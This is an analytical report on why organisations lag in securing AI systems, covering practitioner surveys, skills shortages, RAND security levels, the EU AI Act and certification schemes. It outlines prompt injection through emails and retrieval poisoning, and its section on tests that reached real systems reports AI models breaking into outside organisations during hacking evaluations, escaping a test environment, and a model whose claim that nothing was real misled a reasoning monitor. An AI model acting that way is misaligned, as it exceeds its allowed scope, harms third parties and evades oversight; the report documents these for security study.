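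Most participants had never needed to learn about these attacks. Their company training covered passwords and phishing, and none had come across the subject in an online course. Three had studied it at university, but none could describe a specific defence. Others had heard of it by chance, for example from a podcast. Only one participant, who worked in defence, had colleagues who specialised in machine learning security.

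Training would have solved only part of the problem. Participants also lacked ready-to-use defences, and their machine-learning and security teams had little contact. Someone who understood poisoning might still have had no suitable tool and no time in the project plan to build one.

### What language models changed

Many of the attacks in these studies required technical skill, such as calculating tiny changes to an image that would make a model misread it, but a prompt injection can be an ordinary sentence in an email. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites Microsoft's security team, which calls indirect prompt injection one of the most common techniques in real incidents.

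The same paper describes an experiment on systems that look up documents before answering. Adding a handful of malicious documents to a large collection made such a system give the attacker's chosen answer nearly 90% of the time. If the firm's assistant searches old emails, a stranger can add a document to its collection by emailing the firm.

The people who build AI systems have changed too. Most participants in the four studies worked with data or trained models themselves, but the firm's developer calls a finished model through an API and may never have studied machine learning. This developer needs to know that the model may treat any text it reads as an instruction, and how to restrict what happens when it does, but not how to defend a training run. The risk takes minutes to explain, but restricting its effects is mostly security engineering, which takes much longer to learn.

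### Does a security background make people more concerned?

The data in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) do not support its claim that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning was not. If the claim were right, it would be a good argument for teaching security to machine-learning engineers.

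The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 12 professionals whom they recruited through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for their university's students and alumni. They made six comparisons of experience and education in security, privacy and machine learning. Three had a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for treating a result as more than chance.

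Making six comparisons raises the odds that at least one will look significant by chance. A simple correction divides the 0.05 threshold by six, to about 0.008, and none of the comparisons meets it. The printed p-value for privacy education is 0.001, but this is an arithmetic error, because the formula beside it gives 0.18.

Kakkad and colleagues also made a more basic mistake in using Fisher's exact test. The test should add up the probabilities of every result at least as unlikely as the one observed, but they calculated only the probability of the observed result, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The table compares their values with the correct ones, calculated from the counts in their appendix.

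| Background | Published value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Security experience | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Machine-learning experience | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Privacy experience | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Security education | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Machine-learning education | 0.056 | 0.07 |
| Privacy education | 0.001 | 0.73 |

None of the correct values is below 0.05, even before allowing for the number of comparisons. The counts also show how relevant people think security is to machine learning, not how worried they are about attacks. Only one of the seven people with a security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without one. That is the opposite of the reported pattern, but 12 people are too few to establish either.

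The larger survey by Grosse and colleagues is better evidence. Respondents who knew about machine learning security were more concerned about individual attacks, and those who knew about machine learning were more concerned about some of them. The knowledge may not have caused the concern, since people who are already worried may be more likely to study the subject.

Kakkad and colleagues also tested two training exercises on 15 students. Both were capture-the-flag challenges, in which players solve a security puzzle to find a hidden code. In the first, students fed sentences to a simple model until it could classify six test sentences with confidence, and 12 of the 15 succeeded. In the second, they had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it would stop recognising orders for one kind of cookie, and none of them succeeded.

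Ten of the students specialised in information security and nearly all had done such challenges before, so their existing skills did not quickly carry over to poisoning. But they had only 15 minutes for each task, and almost half thought this was too short for the second. After the exercises, more of them agreed that machine learning and security were connected. The researchers did not test whether the students had become better at protecting a system.

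### Were practitioners right to rank these attacks low?

Low concern may have reflected sensible judgement rather than a lack of skill. One security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that phishing and malware were the main threats and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Seven of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and the researchers accept that harmful attacks may have been rare.

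The 2022 survey supports this view. Only 17.3% of respondents had seen anyone get around an AI system, and just five of the 139 described an actual attack on machine learning. Two reported image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles and doubted anyone had caused them on purpose. Another described workers who sabotaged the training data they were labelling because they feared automation would replace them. Some respondents also had good reasons to think a particular attack would not work on their system. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach the training data.

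*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) disagrees, stating that attacks on machine-learning systems happen far more often than many practitioners realise. Practitioners could easily have missed them, since none of the 21 people in Mink and colleagues' study said they monitored their models for attacks, so the small number of reports was weak evidence that attacks were rare. Even so, a company with one security engineer and a serious phishing problem was probably right to deal with phishing first.

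That reasoning is less convincing for an assistant that reads emails from strangers, because anyone with an email address can try to attack it. Attacks on AI are also no longer so rare. About a fifth of the breached organisations in IBM's 2026 study had an incident involving an AI model or application. But the most common causes of those incidents were compromised connections and badly configured cloud services, so a firm that can develop only one skill should still choose ordinary security engineering.

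### A shortage of people or a shortage of money?

ISC2, a membership body for security professionals, surveyed 16,029 people worldwide for *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025). AI was the skill their teams most often needed (41%), ahead of cloud security (36%). The share reporting a critical or significant need for skills of any kind rose from 44% to 59% in a year.

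SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that employers asked for AI skills in 28.5% of cybersecurity job adverts in the G7 countries, up from 14.2% a year earlier.

Neither figure measures the shortage of people who can secure AI systems. "AI skills" may also mean using AI to spot intruders on an ordinary network, and someone who does that well may know nothing about prompt injection. ISC2 also provides training and certification, so it benefits when employers worry about skills.

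ISC2 asked what caused the shortages, and its answers help to separate a lack of people from a lack of money.

| Cause of skills needs | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cannot find people with the skills | 30% |
| No budget to hire enough people | 29% |
| Cannot keep people with skills in demand | 23% |
| IT department adopts technology before the organisation has the skills to secure it | 21% |
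| Can find people with the skills but cannot afford them | 10% |

Between 29% and 39% of respondents gave at least one of the two budget reasons. The figure is a range because respondents could give more than one cause, so the two groups may overlap. Lack of money was about as common a problem as a lack of candidates, and possibly more common. In addition, 36% of respondents reported cuts to cybersecurity spending in the past year. These answers cover all security skills, though, and candidates may be scarcer for AI security because the field is newer.

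Techitup Middle East reports on a 2026 survey of almost 1,000 people by the training organisation SANS and its certification arm, GIAC. Respondents chose between two descriptions of their staffing problem, and 60% chose a lack of the right people over a lack of people in general. An organisation might lack the right people because nobody suitable applied or because it offered too little pay, and the question does not distinguish between these causes.

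Some organisations may also not be trying very hard to hire people with AI skills. In ISC2's study, 44% of professionals thought AI skills were in high demand, but only 27% of hiring managers prioritised them when recruiting.

The 60-person firm would be unlikely to employ a full-time AI security specialist even if good candidates were plentiful, because it has only one assistant to protect. It needs a few days of a specialist's time each year. Many organisations buy in such help. In ISC2's study, 20% of respondents said their organisation outsourced work to make up for missing skills, and 17% said it hired temporary contractors.

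The supply of experienced people may not improve quickly. SC Media reports that senior-titled roles grew by 65% while junior roles grew by 5.9%. Employers said junior candidates most often lacked practical experience with AI agents (49%) and technical depth in cybersecurity (48%). People usually gain both at work, so companies that hire few juniors now are likely to make experienced staff harder to find later.

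### Training the people already in post

Training existing staff avoids the competition for specialists. In ISC2's *2026 Security Training Trends* (2026), 47% of security leaders named AI as the most pressing skill their organisation was addressing, or planned to address, through training. Nearly three-quarters of large organisations had increased their cybersecurity training budgets. Smaller organisations may find this harder. A quarter of respondents in ISC2's 2025 study said skills shortages had left them without the time or resources to train security staff.

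Specialised courses are becoming easier to find. In 2023, Mink and colleagues knew of no commercial certification in machine learning security, but ISC2 (2026) opened an AI Security Academy on 16 November 2026. *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026) describes a coalition that ISC2 had formed the month before to map out careers in AI security. The academy and the coalition are too new for anyone to know whether they will lead to better-protected systems.

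Many developers will never take a specialist course, and may not need one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, proposes a free online collection of trustworthy tools and guidance, and ranks this proposal first for cost-effectiveness. The collection would include a short "Start here" section for software developers who build with AI but are not security experts. A developer at the firm could use that section to find a safe way to connect a model to a database. It would have to stay short and up to date to be better than the thousands of recommendations that already exist.

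### Can AI tools supply the missing expertise?

AI tools can already do some of the specialist work better than people. OpenAI's GPT-Red was far better than human testers at prompt injection, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network without human help. Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses before criminals do. In ISC2's 2025 study, 25% of respondents said their organisation was turning to AI and automation to make up for missing security skills, though ISC2 did not measure how well this worked.

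People still need some knowledge to use these tools well. In Bappy and colleagues' study of coding assistants, the engineer who spotted the missing ownership check had only about 18 months of professional experience. The researchers concluded that specific security knowledge and a habit of checking mattered more than seniority. They also noted that, as a result, the people who rely most on AI may be the least able to judge whether its work is secure.

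This problem should shrink as models improve and begin to check for flaws without being prompted. But someone would still have to decide what the system should protect and notice when the tool has misinterpreted its instructions.

The firm could use AI tools well by giving them tasks whose results are easy to check. If a tool writes 200 test emails and one makes the assistant reveal another customer's address, an employee with no training in machine learning can see that the assistant has a serious flaw. If all 200 fail, the result is much harder to interpret, because the assistant may be secure or the emails may have been poor attacks. An employee could instead ask the tool how to restrict the database account, then log in with that account and try to open another customer's record. If the database blocks the attempt, that is good evidence that the limit works for that record, whatever the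 model does.

A tool cannot supply knowledge of the business that nobody has written down. For example, it could list everyone at a client company who shares an account and suggest letting them all see the same invoices. But one of them might be a contractor whom the client wants to keep from seeing its prices, and the tool would miss this unless the customer-service manager mentioned it. A firm of this size could sensibly have the manager describe such cases, use an AI tool to draft the threat model and the tests, and bring in an outside specialist for a day or two to look for what both had missed.

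## Why do the best-funded AI developers also struggle?

The leading AI companies employ many of the specialists whom other organisations cannot find or afford, and they can fund long security projects. If they still leave basic security weaknesses, a shortage of money or skills can explain only part of the adoption gap elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because these companies face much stronger attackers than a 60-person firm does.

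### What they have to protect

A leading AI company's most valuable asset is a model's numerical weights. Someone who copied them and had suitable computers could run the model without paying to train it, and could try to remove its safeguards. The company must also protect its training code and methods, its customers' data, and the environments in which it tests unreleased models.

Methods for improving AI are harder to protect than model weights. A company can keep weights in a few data centres and restrict who can reach them. But *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by the US research institute RAND, notes that methods exist in source code, documents, messages and people's heads. An employee can give one away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen in view. RAND lists 44 ways to attack these methods. An earlier RAND study found 38 for weights, according to *Securing AI Model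 Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the AI security company that co-wrote the study.

Test environments now need strong protection, because developers test a model's hacking ability with some of its safeguards switched off. These environments used to look low-risk because everything inside them was fictional.

### RAND's five security levels

In that earlier study, published in 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each should withstand. The time estimates in the table come from *AI Security Priorities*, the 2026 research agenda by Irregular, RAND and others.

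| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Estimated time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None given |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | None given |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and malicious insiders | About one year |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Two to three years |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | At least five years, with government help |

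Outsiders have little information for judging which RAND level a company has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, could offer only a personal estimate because the companies' level was "not publicly stated anywhere". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists many new protections but does not give a RAND level.

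Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that in early April 2026 its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that existing access limits and monitoring could not handle. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

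Much of this work used well-established security controls. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data. It also blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. Anthropic seems to have been short of staff time more than methods or money, and it freed up that time by delaying products.

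### What defence against states would require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of requirements for the highest security level. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as secure buildings and specialised chips.

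Under the draft, a company would keep the weights of its most capable models in enclaves on a network with no outside connections. Each enclave would occupy a single site and have a physical limit on how fast data could leave. If a model's weights took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them. The limit would also obstruct training one model across several sites, which requires moving large amounts of data between them. Staff might have to carry encrypted drives from site to site, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible.

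Some of what the draft calls for cannot yet be bought. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a separate processor. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chip makers do not design against physical attacks. They also call detecting poisoned data an unsolved research problem, and they are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers.

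The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes as a collaboration of AI companies, chip makers, data centre operators and security experts. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. *AI Security Priorities* implies a later date, since five years from early 2026 would be 2031. Either date could be too late, because Thiergart and colleagues intend SL5 mainly for companies close to automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028.

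### Which projects experts would put first

*AI Security Priorities* draws on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, but no more than 14 of them rated the importance of the possible projects. The researchers first invited 30 people to interviews, held five, and drew up a list of 60 projects. Fourteen people at a workshop then added to the list and rated each project's importance from one to five. Seven others then estimated how much effort each project would take.

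The researchers calculated cost-effectiveness as importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1)). The "+ 1" counts the new project, so if nine groups are already working on something, a new one gets a tenth of the credit. The table shows some of the highest-scoring projects on each measure.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states | 46.9 | 0.18 |
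| Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.8 | 0.14 |
| Frameworks for controlling what AI agents can do | 46.0 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing, which protects data during processing | 42.7 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.8 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-tier red teaming | 18.0 | 1.27 |
| Guidance on responding to AI incidents | 11.5 | 1.00 |
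| Online collection of security tools and guidance | 8.8 | 2.29 |

A few changed ratings could reorder the most important projects. The researchers converted ratings of one to five into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so one participant changing a four to a five would raise a project's score by at least six points. Two such changes could lift the project in tenth place, with 35.2 points, above the one in first. The differences in cost-effectiveness are much larger and harder to dismiss. The online collection scored roughly 100 times as high as confidential computing, although participants considered the online collection far less important.

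Some authors could profit from the recommendations, as they declare. Three work for Irregular, including two co-founders who own shares in it. Irregular sells red teaming and audits, which both score well on cost-effectiveness. Its researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop. Another author co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers, who saw this declaration and looked for signs of bias. The scores came from the participants, though the researchers recruited many of them through their own professional networks.

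According to the agenda, problems with distribution, integration, organisational capacity and cost can delay or prevent the adoption of existing fixes. This is the authors' judgement, since they ranked projects and did not measure what companies had adopted.

Even the best-funded AI developers struggle to put confidential computing into practice. It processes data inside a protected area of a chip, which even the computer's operator should be unable to read. Chip makers and cloud providers already sell it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all publicly supported using it to protect AI. But a company that adopts it still has to manage encryption keys on a large scale, fit the required checks into its existing software, and work out how to investigate an incident when its own staff cannot look inside the protected area.

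### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests ran in environments built by another company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither company had noticed, and Anthropic attributed the error to a "misunderstanding" between them.

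Anthropic found the three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) added a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed and which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Two of the organisations in the July report had also not detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them.

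Simple precautions might have prevented all of this. Either company could have checked before each run whether the machines could reach the internet, or watched the logs during the tests. The instructions could also have stated which systems the models were allowed to attack. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that its security drive in the spring had missed tests run by outside partners.

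Anthropic maintains that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, because they happened in another company's environment. This is fair as far as its own network is concerned, but the European standard also requires organisations to examine their suppliers' security. In this case, two expert companies both failed to check the same connection.

Better configuration would have prevented the harm but not the models' behaviour. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It then recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time.

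Monitoring did not fully solve this problem. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests on the incidents. But another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. These findings come from Anthropic's own investigation, but METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, has agreed to carry out another with access to staff and transcripts.

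A similar incident at OpenAI was harder to prevent through careful configuration. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI could not have patched the flaw beforehand, though more layers of defence might have stopped the models.

### An intrusion through business software

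In October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral said its AI agents had taken less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral sells AI security tools and was founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents used weaknesses in business software from other companies. According to Cathedral, they reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service.

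Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These held business contact details for some customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or any model weights. It added that the researchers had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed.

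Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about what the intrusion means, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's coverage. Cathedral called the findings a wake-up call for American companies, because ordinary business software had been enough to get into one of the most advanced. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully followed the rules of Anthropic's flaw-reporting programme, and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

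Each company has a commercial interest in its own version. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, gave a more independent opinion when he reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. He said the researchers had found a significant problem and that every company struggles to manage connected outside software, but that Anthropic could have done better.

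The failed attempts on Anthropic's own software suggest that the company protects its core systems better than the tools around them, but those tools may also hold valuable information. Some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models, and RAND expects messages to be one of the places where algorithmic insights can be found. Neither account says whether these messages contained any.

Suppliers caused trouble in another case. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos to a breach at Mercor, which handles data for AI developers, and traces that breach to one at LiteLLM, another supplier.

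### Is the obstacle cost or speed?

*AI Security Priorities* argues that no company will pay for SL5 on its own. Each added layer of protection costs more than the last, and much of the benefit goes to the rest of society, an externality that also reduces security spending at other firms. Governments can also do things that companies cannot, such as run counterintelligence operations and threaten sanctions against a state that steals weights. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo therefore calls for a national programme to reach that level.

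A company with a 5% chance each year of losing $2 billion through the theft of its model weights, for example, has an expected annual loss of $100 million. Gordon and Loeb's ceiling would justify spending at most about $37 million a year to protect them, which is little against an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion. The company may also lose less than it spent on training the model, because it still has its own copy of the weights. The harm to everyone else could be far greater if the thief used the model for cyberattacks.

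This reasoning works well for SL5 but not for the lower levels, because the agenda estimates that companies can reach SL4 within three years through private investment. It also does not explain the 2026 incidents, because no foreign state was behind them and companies can check whether a test machine can reach the internet without a subsidy.

The evidence from Anthropic fits better with the view that companies can afford more security but put speed first. The company improved its defences within months once it moved engineers and paused products. Pressure to move fast also affected the environments where it trains its models. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was producing these environments faster than it could vet them, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

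A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that do not. Anthropic says it wants a verifiable, industry-wide way to pace development. The argument for coordination is reasonable, though it also suits a company that keeps competing in the meantime. Anthropic still paused some of its work in April and again after the July incidents despite the competition, so companies have at least some choice.

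For SL5, they may have to make that choice before governments agree to help. Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip security features take years to develop and that companies cannot add secure buildings at short notice. A company that designs its next data centre without these protections could still be years away from SL5 even after receiving all the public money it needs.

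## Do laws, procurement rules and insurance raise adoption?

An organisation may not buy a security control that mainly protects other people without pressure from a law, a customer's contract or an insurer. The EU has postponed its main security duties for high-risk AI, so nobody can yet measure their effect. The closest precedent is Cyber Essentials, a UK certification scheme for ordinary cybersecurity.

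### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give them an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. A provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. High-risk systems include AI for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that performs a safety function in regulated products, such as medical devices. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must also have measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

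Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must test the model against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not set a security level comparable to RAND's five, so it is unclear whether a provider must be able to withstand criminals or foreign states.

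*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, changed the dates for high-risk systems but not the wording of Articles 15 and 55.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
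| Article 55, largest general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 also stayed the same. Since that date, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

Article 15 would probably not cover the 60-person firm's customer-service assistant, even if the firm were in the EU, because answering customers' emails is not one of the listed uses. If the firm bought a tool to rank job applicants, Article 15 would apply to the tool's supplier.

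A provider that breaches Article 15 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. If it put the chance of that fine at 1% a year, its expected cost would be €3,000 a year, which would pay for very little security work. The fine will have much more effect if companies believe that someone will check whether they comply.

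The Act could also help small companies get information from their suppliers. If a company turns an AI system it bought into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, explain known limitations and give technical access for testing. The 2026 amendment spelled out these duties and added fines for breaching them. But the duties don't apply if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which a large supplier could do in its standard terms.

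### How harmonised standards fill in the detail

The word "appropriate" gives an engineer little guidance. Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's duties into specific requirements, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. Without such a standard, a provider has to argue that its measures are appropriate, and the authorities may disagree. EN 304 223 does not appear to have harmonised status, so a company selling a recruitment tool could follow all 72 of its provisions and still have to make that argument.

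Providers of general-purpose models can rely on a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union describes these codes as having "limited legal effect" because they do not create the same presumption.

Some providers of high-risk systems will have another way to comply, through the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of products with digital elements. If a high-risk AI system falls under that law and meets its main cybersecurity requirements, the authorities must treat it as also meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The rule already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the 2026 amendment repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible. It should save duplicate paperwork. The Cyber Resilience Act covers digital products of all kinds, so the rule's effect on AI security will depend on whether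 manufacturers consider attacks such as data poisoning when they assess a product's risks.

### The case for and against the delay

The European Parliament and the Council said the delay was mainly because the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing compliance were all late. They concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably.

This argument is reasonable for the parts of Article 15 that are hard to interpret, because a provider that guessed what "appropriate" meant in 2026 might have had to redo the work once a standard appeared. The argument is weaker for access limits, logging and incident plans, which providers could have adopted without a harmonised standard. The EU could have introduced those duties first, although it would still have needed authorities to enforce them.

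The delay also rewards companies that waited, because those that prepared for August 2026 paid for work that their competitors could put off. The early preparers may be slower to prepare next time. The amendment calls on the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time to avoid further delays, but some deadlines are tight. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale, three months before the duties for listed uses begin.

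The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A supplier that sells even one unit of a recruitment tool in November 2027, before the deadline, could therefore keep selling the same type and model for years without meeting Article 15. This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, even when a redesign would make the product safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

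### Are organisations ready for the law?

*From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 professionals in early 2026, a few months before the AI Act's original deadline, and interviewed ten experts, most of them based in Germany. Fourteen of the 15 considered the Act at least "rather important" to their organisation or projects, but only one reported that the requirements were fully implemented and monitored. Six said their organisations were trying out measures or adapting their processes, and four said theirs were systematically following developments.

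Almost half of the respondents spent less than ten hours a month working out which legal duties applied to their projects and checking that they met them. One said the main difficulty was finding the capacity for this work under daily delivery pressures. Others were unsure how to apply the Act to a particular project.

The survey is too small to show how common these problems are. Its respondents volunteered, and Lai and colleagues believe the sample leans towards organisations already interested in the Act, so others may be even less prepared. The questions covered the whole Act, including transparency and data quality, so a company could have been further ahead on cybersecurity than on the rest. The researchers were also exploring an AI tool to automate this work, so they had some incentive to find that current methods fell short.

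Security staff do not always know what the law says. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. Nineteen were in the EU. One of them was convinced there were no regulations "at all" on using language models in this work, while another called the regulations "showstoppers", especially for automation. The first was mistaken, since EU data protection law applies when a team gives a language model logs that contain personal data.

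These interviews were about using AI to defend networks, so they do not show whether the same people would misunderstand Article 15. Thurner and colleagues conducted them between January 2025 and April 2026, when the rules and their dates were still changing. But people who disagree about whether any law applies to their work are unlikely to agree on which controls a law requires.

### What Cyber Essentials achieved

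The UK government launched the Cyber Essentials certificate in 2014 and soon required it for some government contracts. To get it, an organisation must have basic controls in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection against malicious software, and software updates. Cyber Essentials Plus adds an external technical check.

More than ten years later, DSIT found in its Breaches Survey that 5% of UK businesses held the basic certificate.

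| Measure, 2025/26 | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of Cyber Essentials | 17% | 64% |
| Reported controls in all five areas | 24% | 70% |
| Held Cyber Essentials | 5% | 35% |
| Held Cyber Essentials Plus | 2% | 12% |
| Required suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials | 3% | 26% |

The overall figure doesn't show how fast adoption has grown recently. In one year, the share of large businesses with the certificate rose from 21% to 35%, and the share of small ones rose from 5% to 12%. The sample included only 155 large businesses, so the exact size of their increase is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

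Customers probably contributed to this growth. The share of large businesses that required their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials rose from 10% to 26% over the same year. One small technology business told Ipsos it was looking into the certificate "purely because clients are asking for it". A large property company had begun to require Cyber Essentials Plus from new suppliers because it did not want to rely on the suppliers' own assurances.

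Insurers also influenced some organisations. One charity said insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without at least Cyber Essentials. Another had never found the scheme very useful but was considering the Plus certificate because more insurers were asking for it. Some organisations had a security reason, such as finding gaps they would otherwise have missed. Ipsos did not count how many of the organisations it interviewed had each motive.

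Old equipment or a poor fit with the scheme kept other organisations from adopting it fully. A large manufacturer could not qualify because its machines depended on outdated software. A charity found that the scheme did not suit its structure and systems, so it followed the requirements only loosely. A company with an AI system could have similar trouble if a certificate assumed that the company had trained its own model or could inspect the one it bought.

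Certificates are an imperfect measure of security. Twice as many large businesses reported having all five types of control as held the certificate, so many seem to have the controls without being certified. Some certified businesses may already have had most of the controls and sought the certificate to satisfy a client. Across all businesses, 24% had controls in all five areas, up from 21% a year earlier but below the 29% in 2020/21. These figures do not show that certification failed, because the share of businesses with a certificate rose by only two percentage points in the past year. Even if every new holder had started with no controls, the effect on the overall figure would have been small.

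Official advice alone has had a modest effect. In the same survey, 58% of businesses recalled at least one of the government's cybersecurity campaigns, schemes or guides when Ipsos named them. Of those, 38% had changed something as a result and 46% had done nothing. About 22% of all businesses had therefore acted on official advice, and the change could be as small as updating antivirus software. Far fewer had obtained a certificate, but that requires controls in all five areas.

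### What insurers can and cannot do

Insurers can influence security by charging secure customers less or refusing to cover insecure ones, but only among businesses that want cover. DSIT found that 47% of UK businesses had some insurance against cyber risks, but only 10% had a dedicated policy. Most of the other insured businesses were covered through a broader business policy, and their insurers may have asked few questions about security. Another 22% of businesses did not know whether they had cover.

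Among businesses without cyber insurance, 39% did not know it existed and 34% said it was not a budget priority. One large transport business chose not to buy it and spent the money on recovering faster from an attack. Businesses that did value insurance often wanted the insurer's advice and practical help as much as the financial cover, so an insurer could encourage better AI security without making it a condition of cover.

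Some insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Under an exclusion, the business bears more of the loss itself, which should make it more careful. But the exclusion doesn't specify which controls to adopt, and a business that never reads its policy may not notice the exclusion until it makes a claim.

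Requiring particular controls would be more useful, but insurers would need to know which ones reduce claims. They have decades of data on fires and car accidents but much less on prompt injection. For now, they could ask about controls that are easy to check. For example, an insurer would learn much more by asking the 60-person firm for a test result showing that its database limits the assistant to the sender's record than by asking whether the firm has an AI security policy.

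### Government contracts and legislation

Public bodies can require security controls from their suppliers without a new law. Suggestions from AI security providers in DSIT's market survey included having public or private buyers require the UK's AI code in procurement, as many do with Cyber Essentials, and having cyber insurers demand certain controls. These were individual suggestions and do not show how many providers agreed.

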